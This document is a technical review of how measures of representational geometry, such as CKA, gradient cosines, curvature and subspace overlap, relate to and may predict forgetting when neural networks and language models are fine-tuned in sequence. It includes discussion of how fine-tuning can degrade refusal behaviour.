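# Representational geometry as a predictor of interference in sequential training

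## Sequential training, forgetting and the ways geometry is measured

Sequential training means training a neural network on one task or dataset and then on another, without going back to the first. Most language models go through it several times. A developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a smaller dataset for a new purpose, when the model can already write, reason and decline dangerous requests. The new training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The old abilities depend on the same weights, so some of them tend to get worse. Forgetting here means the rise in loss (the measure of error that training reduces), or the fall in score, on an old task after training on a new one.

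Suppose a developer wants to train an aligned model, one already trained to be useful and to refuse harmful requests, on a new dataset of medical notes. The developer needs to know which old abilities this will damage. Training the model and testing it afterwards takes a full training run for each candidate dataset, and finds only the damage that someone thought to test for. It would be much better to predict the damage from measurements on the starting model. For more than thirty years, researchers have looked for such measurements in geometry, meaning the distances, angles and shared directions among a network's internal activations and, later, among its gradients and weight changes too.

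*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour among the things that fine-tuning can degrade. Even training data with no harmful content can weaken refusals. The size of the damage varies widely. A survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) includes one study that found a loss of about 2% on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), another that found about 10%, and a third in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed.

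Almost any further training causes some forgetting. Interference is the part that depends on which new task the network learns. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that forgetting varies significantly with the choice of second task even when the first-task solution stays the same. Properties of the old solution alone therefore cannot fully explain forgetting, and a useful predictor must also depend on the new data.

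### Catastrophic interference, 1989 to 1999

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) gave the standard demonstration of the problem, which *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes in its review of the first decade of work. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that have a 1 in them (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that have a 2 in them. Within one to five trials of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right. Ratcliff soon found the same rapid forgetting in networks of other sizes and types. People forget more gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found when they had volunteers learn nonsense syllables paired with adjectives, and then the same syllables paired with new adjectives.

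McCloskey and Cohen attributed the collapse to the single set of shared weights that also makes such networks useful. French proposed, more specifically, that forgetting is largely a consequence of overlap between internal representations, so less overlap should mean less forgetting. A distributed representation codes each item across many hidden units, each of which also helps code many other items. If a unit is active for both 1+5 and 2+5, adjusting its outgoing weights to correct the answer to 2+5 also changes the answer to 1+5.

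The early experiments mostly supported this. French added a training step that raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered the rest, so that each item used fewer units. Forgetting dropped significantly, as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. In ALCOVE, a model whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a preferred point, widening the response region increased both overlap and interference. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* summarises another technique, which pushed the hidden representation of each new item away from that of the previous one according to how different their correct answers were. This also greatly reduced forgetting. These interventions are stronger evidence than correlations, though each changes more about the network than overlap alone. However, networks with sparse codes generalised less well to new examples and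 were worse at telling items apart.

In the same decade, McRae and Hetherington showed that in highly structured domains, a network pretrained on random samples from the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference in later learning. Language models start from extensive pretraining, which may be part of why their forgetting usually shows up as lower scores and seldom as total erasure. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed a second measure of forgetting, called "savings", which is based on how long the network takes to relearn the old items. The original studies had used exact recognition, in which the network fails on an item if any output unit is more than 0.5 from its correct value. Networks that failed this test completely could often relearn the items very fast, so some of the old knowledge had survived, though later work found cases where it had not.

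### Comparing representations

Most measures of representational geometry start from a table $X$ of a network's activations, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $p$ neurons in a layer.

The simplest is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). It can compare any two vectors with the same number of entries, so researchers apply it to activations, gradients and weight changes. What counts as a large value depends on the dimension. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine within roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, so 0.05 is about three times the chance spread for activations of width 4,096, and more than a thousand times the chance spread for gradients with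 a billion entries. Real activations often share a large common component that raises every cosine, so subtracting the mean first can change the result considerably.

Principal angles extend the idea from single directions to subspaces, the lines, planes and higher-dimensional equivalents that a set of vectors spans. Take two subspaces of dimension $k$ and write $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ for matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each. The cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$, and a common summary of subspace overlap is their mean square:

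$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2}{k}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Two planes through the origin in ordinary space always share a line, so one of their angles is zero; the other is the tilt between them as one would picture it. Random subspaces of dimension $k$ in $d$ dimensions overlap by $k/d$ on average, which is the number to beat.

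Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to the field with a neat piece of reasoning. Neuron 7 in one network need not correspond to neuron 7 in another, so comparing neurons directly is hopeless. But each network also defines a similarity between every pair of *inputs*, and those two tables of similarities are comparable. With the mean of each column subtracted, linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, and it reduces to

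$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions relative to others does. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure sensitive to such stretching because they proved that any index unchanged by all invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of inputs, and so can't distinguish between them.

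CKA requires row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y to come from the same input or from paired inputs, so it cannot directly compare old-task inputs with new-task inputs inside one model. Research on forgetting usually uses it to compare representations of the same inputs before and after the new training. *RL's Razor* (2025), which studies why online reinforcement learning forgets less, gives the same formula.

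### How far to trust CKA

CKA can be low even when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a subset of the points far enough in one direction lowers the score, typically to a very small value if only one point moves relative to the rest. The shift may have no effect on the next layer. In one test, they translated part of the last-layer representations of 10,000 images in a direction that left the class boundaries intact. CKA quickly fell to zero, although one linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. They then retrained a small image classifier to reach chosen CKA values while preserving its outputs. Its accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all its layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it in a separate run. *Contravariance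 Theory* (2026) goes further and proves that pairs of networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

CKA can also be high when two representations have nothing in common. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared matrices of random numbers and found that the uncorrected score rose as the number of features grew relative to the number of samples. The approximation they quote for this chance level gives about 0.89 for pure noise with 500 prompts and two layers of width 4,096, which would be an ordinary set-up for a language model. Real activations vary along far fewer effective directions than noise does, so the inflation in practice should be smaller. A debiased version of CKA brings the score for unrelated matrices to zero.

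Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often compute similarity for many pairs of layers and report the highest score, although the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one table, recomputing the score exactly as the study reports it, and counting only what exceeds a high quantile of the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the reported evidence from CKA that large models converge on a common representation disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself make the evidence disappear. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, whereas at a fixed layer the trend in language-model size kept its sign. The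 dispute over whether different models resemble each other remains open, but studies of forgetting can avoid the selection problem by fixing the layer before looking at the scores.

CKA can still be useful despite these problems. Davari and colleagues say that the transformations they exploit may never arise in many applications. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment with deleted neurons in which CKA tracked changes in behaviour better than measures based on canonical correlation. The survey also notes that little work has examined the link between similar representations and similar behaviour. A fall in CKA after fine-tuning is at most a reason to test whether the model has lost the ability in question.

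### Gradients, curvature and weight changes

Other measures skip the activations and ask directly how the old loss responds when the weights move. Let $\theta$ be the weights before the new training, $\Delta$ the change that the training makes to them, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the loss on the old task. The gradient $g$ lists how fast $L_{\text{old}}$ rises with each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the square table of second derivatives: it records how fast those slopes themselves change. The standard expansion, which *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) writes out with an error that grows as the cube of the distance moved, is

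$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;\approx\; g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

The view that opposing gradients cause interference is based on the gradient term $g\cdot\Delta$, and the view that curvature determines what is lost is based on the curvature term $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$.

One step of plain gradient descent on the new task is $\Delta=-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the gradient term becomes $-\eta\,g\cdot g_{\text{new}}$. If the two gradients have a negative cosine, which is called gradient conflict, this term is positive and the old loss rises.

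Because of the curvature term, two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose two directions in weight space have curvatures 100 and 0.01. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first and by 0.00005 along the second. When the old task is at a minimum of its loss, $g$ is zero and only the curvature term is left. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) uses that assumption to bound forgetting by $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the expansion to models tuned on safety tasks, and checks whether they are at such a minimum by looking at training losses and the sizes of gradient updates.

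The bound is loose because few updates point along the single steepest direction. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, split the curvature term into factors that are easier to interpret:

$$\text{forgetting}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\times\underbrace{\alpha}_{\text{alignment}}\times\underbrace{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}_{\text{size of update}}\times\underbrace{\bar h}_{\text{average curvature}}$$

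Here $\bar h$ is the average curvature over random directions, and $\alpha$ is the curvature along the actual update divided by $\bar h$, so a random update has $\alpha$ near 1. In the experiments, the curvature estimate tracked the early rise in old-task loss, while the gradient term alone captured little of it and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Nobody writes down $H$ for a language model, since a billion weights would mean a table of $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers can still find its largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying $H$ into a vector, which never requires the full table; *Chained Tuning* does this with 50 random training samples. The usual substitute for $H$ is the Fisher matrix,

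$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

an average over inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ drawn from the model itself. It needs only first derivatives, and it agrees with the expected Hessian when the model's predictions match the data. Even so, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the full matrix too expensive for large language models and looks for a cheaper stand-in among the dominant singular directions of the pretrained weights. Many methods keep only the diagonal of $F$, one number per weight, and so lose all information about weights that matter in combination.

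The last group of tools looks at $\Delta$ itself. A task vector is simply the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before, $\tau=\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}}$, and researchers compare task vectors by their cosine or by the overlap of the subspaces they span. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts what $\Delta$ can be. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

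$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\;A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an update of rank $r=8$ requires training 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in full fine-tuning. The change to each matrix has at most eight independent directions, so measuring subspace overlap takes little computation.

### Refusal and the circuits behind it

A safety-relevant circuit is the set of internal components that cause a safety behaviour, such as refusing a request for help with a weapon. The components might be attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words), groups of neurons, or single directions in activation space. Many components become active when a harmful request comes in, but most of them may only represent its topic. To show that a component belongs to the circuit, a researcher has to delete it or overwrite its activation,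 and check whether the refusals stop while other behaviour stays the same.

The usual outcome measure is the attack success rate (ASR). A tester puts a fixed set of harmful requests to the model and a judge decides which replies comply:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{harmful requests asked}}$$

The term "attack success rate" (ASR) comes from research on deliberate attacks, but it is also used when a model has only undergone ordinary fine-tuning. The judge may be a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot", or a second language model that grades the reply. Phrase-matching counts incoherent text as a success because it contains no refusal, so a model that fine-tuning has broken can look dangerous. Small test sets add noise. With 100 requests and an ASR of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

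The ASR also fits the geometry poorly because the expansion above describes a smooth change in loss, whereas each reply either refuses or does not. Refusal can become less likely for a long time while the ASR stays at zero, and then many requests can start to succeed at once. A predictor could therefore be right about the loss and still look useless when tested against the ASR, or the reverse.

### Forecasts, early readings and after-the-fact correlations

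How much a measurement helps the developer with the medical notes depends on when it can be made. A forecast uses only the starting model and the data, so it can be made before the new training begins. An early reading uses a few training steps or a few test results. An after-the-fact correlation links forgetting to a quantity that can be computed only once training is over, so it may help explain what happened but comes too late to help choose a dataset. *Behavioral Experiments* noted in 2021 that most earlier analyses required the second training to be finished, and proposed using the first gradient of the new task instead.

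| Measure | What it compares | What it needs | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between activations | Old-task and new-task inputs in one model | Starting model, inputs from both tasks | Forecast |
| Principal angles between activation subspaces | The directions that each task's inputs occupy | Starting model, inputs from both tasks | Forecast |
| Cosine between gradients | The directions in which each task pushes the weights | Starting model, training examples from both tasks | Forecast |
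| Hessian or Fisher matrix | Sensitivity of the old loss in different directions | Starting model, old-task data | Forecast of fragility in general |
| Curvature along the update, $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ | The old task's sensitive directions and the actual change | The above, plus $\Delta$ | Early reading with a partial $\Delta$; otherwise after the fact |
| CKA before and after | One set of inputs in the old and new model | Both models | Early reading from a checkpoint; otherwise after the fact |
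| Task vector | Weights before and after | Both models | After the fact |

A measurement that is very accurate at the start of training can still fail to predict the result at the end. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, nudged the weights of language models during LoRA fine-tuning and built a linear model of how the nudges changed each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable alternative. On fresh nudges, its predictions correlated with the true changes at 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting one fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the linear model, far outside the region where it held. The linear behaviour also depended on plain stochastic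 gradient descent. Under Adam, which most fine-tuning uses in some form, it broke down after about ten steps.

Su and Zhang did obtain an upper bound on the probability that a run pushes a fact's margin down to a boundary near zero. A simplified version of the bound failed in 14 of 112 conditions. The complete version held in all 112, but it certifies only facts whose measured response changes little over the run compared with their distance from the boundary. It also requires a full reference run on the new data, so in the terms used here it is closer to a rehearsal than to a forecast. It is still useful to a developer who plans many runs from the same starting point.

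A predictor must also beat simple baselines, above all the size of the update. Training longer or at a higher learning rate moves the weights further, so forgetting tends to rise, CKA with the original model tends to fall, and almost any measure of change grows. A study that pools short and long runs will therefore find that these quantities correlate, whether or not geometry contributes anything. Some of the baselines are strong. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the forgetting at each step by the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Its method, which does not measure angles or overlap, lowers the learning rate on high-loss batches and reduced forgetting by 93% on average at the same new-task performance.

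The fair baseline depends on what the developer wants to rank. For ranking several datasets by their effect on refusals, the obvious baseline is the size of the update each one produces. When the developer is instead ranking several abilities under one dataset, update size is the same for every ability, so it can't separate them. The baseline in that case is general fragility, measured by how narrow each ability's margin is or how much the ability suffers under a random weight change of the same length as the update.

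Experimenters can also hold size constant directly. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, as it learns new facts and loses old ones. At each evaluation, the paper subtracts the strongest direction from the update to each of 112 weight matrices and tests the edited model. This direction accounts for about 15% of a typical update's squared length. The edit keeps the loss on ordinary text close to its value before fine-tuning. As a control, the paper subtracts a random rank-one matrix of the same size, because any recovery might otherwise come just from making the update smaller.

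## The view that overlapping representations cause interference

In the 1990s, French proposed that networks forget because old and new items share hidden units. This is still the most intuitive account of interference. The current version is that new learning harms performance on an old task to the extent that both tasks use the same features, where a feature is anything the network computes from its input on the way to an output. If this is right, the developer with the medical notes could predict interference before training by running both kinds of input through the starting model and measuring how much their representations overlap.

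Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave a short mathematical argument for this view. Treat the network's output as a weighted sum of features, $f(x)=\theta\cdot g(x)$, and suppose that the new training changes only the weights $\theta$, while the features $g$ stay as the old task left them. One gradient step on the new data then changes the output on an old input $x$ by

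$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\big(g(x)\cdot g(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over the new training examples $x'$ and $L$ is the new task's loss. Each new example contributes a product of two factors. One is the overlap between its features and those of the old input. The other is how strongly the loss still pushes on the output for that new example, which for squared error is proportional to the model's remaining error.

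If the overlap is zero for every new example, the old output never changes, however long the training lasts. So in this model, forgetting requires overlap, but overlap alone doesn't cause it. If the new data are identical to the old data, overlap is at its maximum, and the second round of training simply continues the first.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested the argument on a small network that learned to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses. They rotated the second task's features by a chosen angle to reduce the overlap, and forgetting fell. When they made the two tasks' features orthogonal, the network forgot nothing even though its final-layer weights still changed a great deal, so the size of the update can't be what determines forgetting, at least in this toy setting.

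### Which layers forget

Real networks change their features as they learn. To see which layers change most, Ramasesh and colleagues trained image classifiers of three standard designs on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then on the other five. The two tasks shared every layer except the output layer. The researchers used CKA to compare each layer's representation of the same images before and after training on the second task. The layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

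A low CKA score alone does not prove damage, but two interventions also suggested that the forgetting came mainly from changes in the highest layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their values from before the second task restored much more of the accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of low layers.

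The network also lost less information about the old classes than expected from its scores. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to recognise the old classes from the internal activations of the network that had forgotten them. As a control, they did the same with an untrained network.

| Old-task accuracy | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
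| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear classifier on the activations afterwards | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

These results complicate the simplest version of the view. The lowest layers serve both tasks, since the second task can use them frozen, but they account for little of the forgetting. In terms of the formula, the tasks overlapped in these layers, but there was little left to correct because the second task could use the shared features as they were.

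Ramasesh and colleagues also found that the networks forgot less when they trained only the new output layer for the first few epochs (passes through the data) before training the whole network. They suggest that a freshly initialised output layer contributes to forgetting when it is trained together with the shared layers. A plausible reason, based on the formula, is that training the output layer alone reduces the error on the new task before the shared layers start to change.

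### Why similar tasks sometimes interfere less

Two of the experiments in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to separate two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then learned a second pair of classes. It forgot less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals, so similarity seemed to reduce forgetting. In the other, the network first learned four classes (deer, dogs, ships and trucks) and then cats and horses. It generally forgot the old animal classes more than the object classes, so similarity seemed to increase forgetting.

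Ramasesh and colleagues explain both results by what the network had already learned to distinguish. Training only on ships and trucks doesn't require a network to represent animals differently from objects. Every new pair of classes therefore uses much the same features, and the slightly less similar pair causes more forgetting. A network trained on both animals and objects already represents them so differently that training on more animals leaves its representations of objects mostly unchanged. Forgetting would then be low for very similar or very different tasks and worst in between, a pattern usually called the inverted U.

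A forecast of interference therefore has to measure similarity in the starting model's own representations. The same two datasets may overlap heavily in one model and barely in another, however similar they look to a human reader.

The paper tests the explanation in several ways. Forgetting decreased when the first task included a third class of assorted "other" images, which encourages the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently. In a harder setting based on CIFAR-100, a network learned six broad categories. The medium mammals then changed from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons, and the small mammals from hamsters and mice to shrews and squirrels. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot the large carnivores (bears and leopards) more than the electrical devices, food containers and vehicles.

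The most direct test blends the old data with the new, using a mixing parameter $\lambda$:

$$x_\lambda=\lambda x_{\text{new}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{old}},\qquad y_\lambda=\lambda y_{\text{new}}+(1-\lambda)y_{\text{old}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the second task repeats the old data, and at $\lambda=1$ its data is entirely new. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values. However, $\lambda$ changes the images and the labels together, so the experiment cannot show which change causes the peak in forgetting.

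### The smallest example

A linear model with one input per task is enough to distinguish overlap from interference. Let the model be $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with $w=0$ at the start of training. The old task has a single input $x_1$ of length 1 with label $y_1$. Gradient descent can only move $w$ along $x_1$, so it converges to $w=y_1x_1$, where the error is zero.

The new task is another input of length 1, $x_2$, at an angle $\theta$ to $x_1$. Call the model's error on it before the new training $r$. Training adds $r\,x_2$ to the weights, which removes the error on $x_2$ and changes the answer on $x_1$ by $r\,x_2\cdot x_1=r\cos\theta$. The squared error on the old task, which was zero, is now

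$$r^2\cos^2\theta$$

This is again the overlap multiplied by what the model still had to learn, with both factors squared.

Now suppose that the same true function, $y=w^*\cdot x$, supplies both labels. Split the new input into a part along $x_1$ and a part along a perpendicular direction $n$, so that $x_2=\cos\theta\,x_1+\sin\theta\,n$. The model already handles the part along $x_1$ correctly. Its error comes only from the other part, so $r=c\sin\theta$, where $c=w^*\cdot n$ is the slope of the true function in the direction that the old task left unexplored. The old-task error becomes

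$$c^2\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$$

Interference follows an inverted U as inputs become more similar, because it depends on the product of how much is left to learn and how much the inputs overlap. Nearly identical inputs leave almost nothing to learn and nearly perpendicular inputs barely overlap, so the product is largest halfway between.

The curve changes if the new labels contradict the old task's rule, so that the error $r$ stays the same size however close the inputs are. Then only the $\cos^2\theta$ factor varies, and the most similar tasks interfere most.

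| Angle between the inputs | Old-task error, same true function | Old-task error, contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | $r^2$ |
| 30° | $0.1875\,c^2$ | $0.75\,r^2$ |
| 45° | $0.25\,c^2$ | $0.5\,r^2$ |
| 60° | $0.1875\,c^2$ | $0.25\,r^2$ |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

At 0°, both columns describe the same pair of inputs, but the old task is untouched in one and completely overwritten in the other. Unless the inputs have no overlap, one cannot predict interference from their similarity without also knowing whether the required outputs agree.

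If some of the medical notes concern overdoses, their representations probably overlap with those of harmful requests about poisons. The refusals should still be fairly safe if the training answers are close to what the aligned model would have written, because $r$ is then small. But if the answers comply where the model would have refused, $r$ is large and the overlap makes the interference worse. A developer who measures only how similar the fine-tuning data are to the alignment data is therefore measuring just one of the two factors.

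### Linear regression and tangent kernels

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved the general version of the example for tasks with many inputs and one shared true function. After one pass through two tasks, with the data and the true function scaled to have size at most 1, forgetting is at most

$$\tfrac12\max_i\,\cos^2\theta_i\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

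where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two sets of inputs. The factor of ½ appears because they average the error over both tasks, and the error on the second task is zero. The model is certain to forget nothing, whatever the shared function, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

The angle that causes the most forgetting changes if the model alternates between the tasks. By their formula, it is 45° after one round, 30° after two and about 18° after five. The worst-case forgetting over the same rounds shrinks from 0.125 to 0.053 and then to 0.019. Alternating isn't strictly sequential training, but "intermediate" clearly doesn't mean one fixed angle, even in a linear model.

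Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences in which each task is very similar to the one before, yet the model ends up forgetting almost everything. The small angles add up until the solutions to the last task are nearly perpendicular to those to most of the earlier tasks. This result is more worrying for a developer who fine-tunes the same model many times, who would miss the problem by comparing each new dataset only with the previous one.

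Two years earlier, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, had concluded that forgetting becomes more likely the more closely two tasks align. They studied the limit in which training changes a very wide network so little that it behaves like a linear model. The features in this limit are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, and the table of dot products between them is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For one new task, their bound on the squared change in the old predictions is

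$$\sigma_1^2\;\cos^2\theta_{\min}\;\lVert M\tilde y\rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the old task's features, $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest principal angle between the old and new features, and $\tilde y$ is the model's remaining error on the new task. The matrix $M$ reweights this error according to the structure of the new data.

Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the looseness of this bound. The bound has the same form as $r^2\cos^2\theta$ in the one-input example, and similar tasks look worst only if the remaining error stays fixed as the angle shrinks. When both tasks share a true function, the error shrinks too. Doan and colleagues note that a model with no error on the new task has nothing to learn and so forgets nothing, but their summary emphasises the angle.

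The paper's experiments support the claim that overlap matters. On Rotated MNIST, a sequence of tasks made by rotating images of handwritten digits, lower overlap between the first and fifteenth tasks was associated with a smaller drop in accuracy on the first. Plain training produced average forgetting of 29.6 percentage points. A method that stores gradient directions from old tasks and removes them from each new update reduced this to 16.5, and a version that stores the principal directions reduced it to 11.7. However, the theory assumes that the tangent features stay constant during training, and the paper's measurements show the kernel drifting steadily on the MNIST tasks.

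Plain training also forgot about half as much (14.9 points) on Permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels in a different random order, which destroys most of the resemblance between tasks. This fits the idea that aligned tasks interfere more, but it fits the inverted U equally well, since rotated digits are a reasonable candidate for intermediate similarity.

### Similar features and similar outputs

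The linear-regression results cover tasks with different inputs but the same true function. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) instead changes the function and keeps the input distribution fixed. A "student" network learns to reproduce the labels that a fixed "teacher" network gives to random inputs, and partway through training a second teacher replaces the first. The student keeps the same hidden layer but uses separate output weights for each teacher.

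Lee and colleagues derived equations that predict the student's error throughout training when the number of input dimensions is very large, and simulations with 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predictions. In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to learn both tasks. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity, measured as the cosine between the two teachers' input weights. They suggest that the student can easily use a separate hidden unit for each of two perpendicular teachers but has more difficulty separating correlated ones.

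When the teachers' input weights were identical, the student started to forget quickly after the switch but then recovered, and its error on the old task levelled off at a fairly low value. When the weights were perpendicular, the student didn't forget at first but did later. Measuring error just after the switch would therefore rank these two cases incorrectly relative to intermediate similarity, or at least exaggerate how much forgetting identical features cause.

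Lee and colleagues also separated similarity between tasks' features from similarity between their readouts (the weights from features to output), which most earlier work had combined. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. In simulations of wide networks that varied both similarities, peak forgetting was lowest when the features were perpendicular and the readouts identical. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the features and readouts were both identical. For a fixed total of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal.

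Disagreement between tasks is probably less harmful here than in a language model, because the student has separate output weights for each task and can give different answers to the same input. A language model has one output layer for all tasks, so two tasks that require different replies to the same prompt compete directly, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

### Where the inverted U breaks down

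The inverted U also depends on how much spare capacity the model has. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression in which the second task is a random rotation of the first, with the same labels. It measures dissimilarity as the share $\alpha$ of dimensions that the rotation affects. When the model has far more dimensions than the data occupy, worst-case expected forgetting is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$ in normalised units, which peaks at $\alpha=0.5$. When the data fill all the dimensions, it is $2\alpha$, which is highest for the least similar tasks.

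In a space with many dimensions, a randomly rotated direction is almost perpendicular to the original, so a complete rotation leaves little overlap. In two dimensions, the average angle between the original and rotated lines is only 45°, which is the worst case in the analysis of Evron and colleagues. Tasks that seem maximally dissimilar from their descriptions can therefore have intermediate similarity in the space where learning happens.

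Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. They shuffled the pixels in a central square of varying size in 28-by-28 images of digits and letters. In a network with hidden layers of 400 units, forgetting was worst when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide, which covers roughly a third to three quarters of the image. In smaller networks, with 20 units per layer for digits and 40 for letters, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling an intermediate square was about as harmful as shuffling the whole image. A large language model fine-tuned on a modest dataset has much spare capacity by this standard, so the inverted U is the better guess if the results for linear models carry over.

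The view that overlapping representations cause interference may not carry over to language models. The theorems concern linear models or very wide networks, and the experiments use small networks, mostly trained on small images. In language models, some forgetting is unrelated to how similar the data are, which is one reason to study curvature instead.

The similarity scales don't match either. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 is an even blend of two images, a cosine of 0.5 between teachers is an angle of 60°, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 means that half the dimensions rotate. In the neural-network experiments, the researchers located the peak by training on the second task and observing the result. To forecast interference from the inverted U, a developer would need to know before training where a dataset falls on the curve, and none of these scales provides that for a language model.

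Experiments in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, have not confirmed the pattern so far. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted online in 2026, Graham (2023) trained agents to cross a map of connected junctions in as few steps as possible. Graham then trained them on an altered map and compared their performance on the original map before and after. In 100 trials at each of three map sizes, similarity between the maps had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. For the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was higher for very similar and very different maps than for those in between, the reverse of the inverted U.

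This is weak evidence against the overlap view. The trials included few maps at the extremes of similarity, and results varied widely, with some differences in the thousands of steps. Graham defined forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so improvements also counted as forgetting. Most importantly, the agents stored a separate value for each action at each junction in a lookup table rather than using a neural network, so there were no distributed features for two tasks to share.

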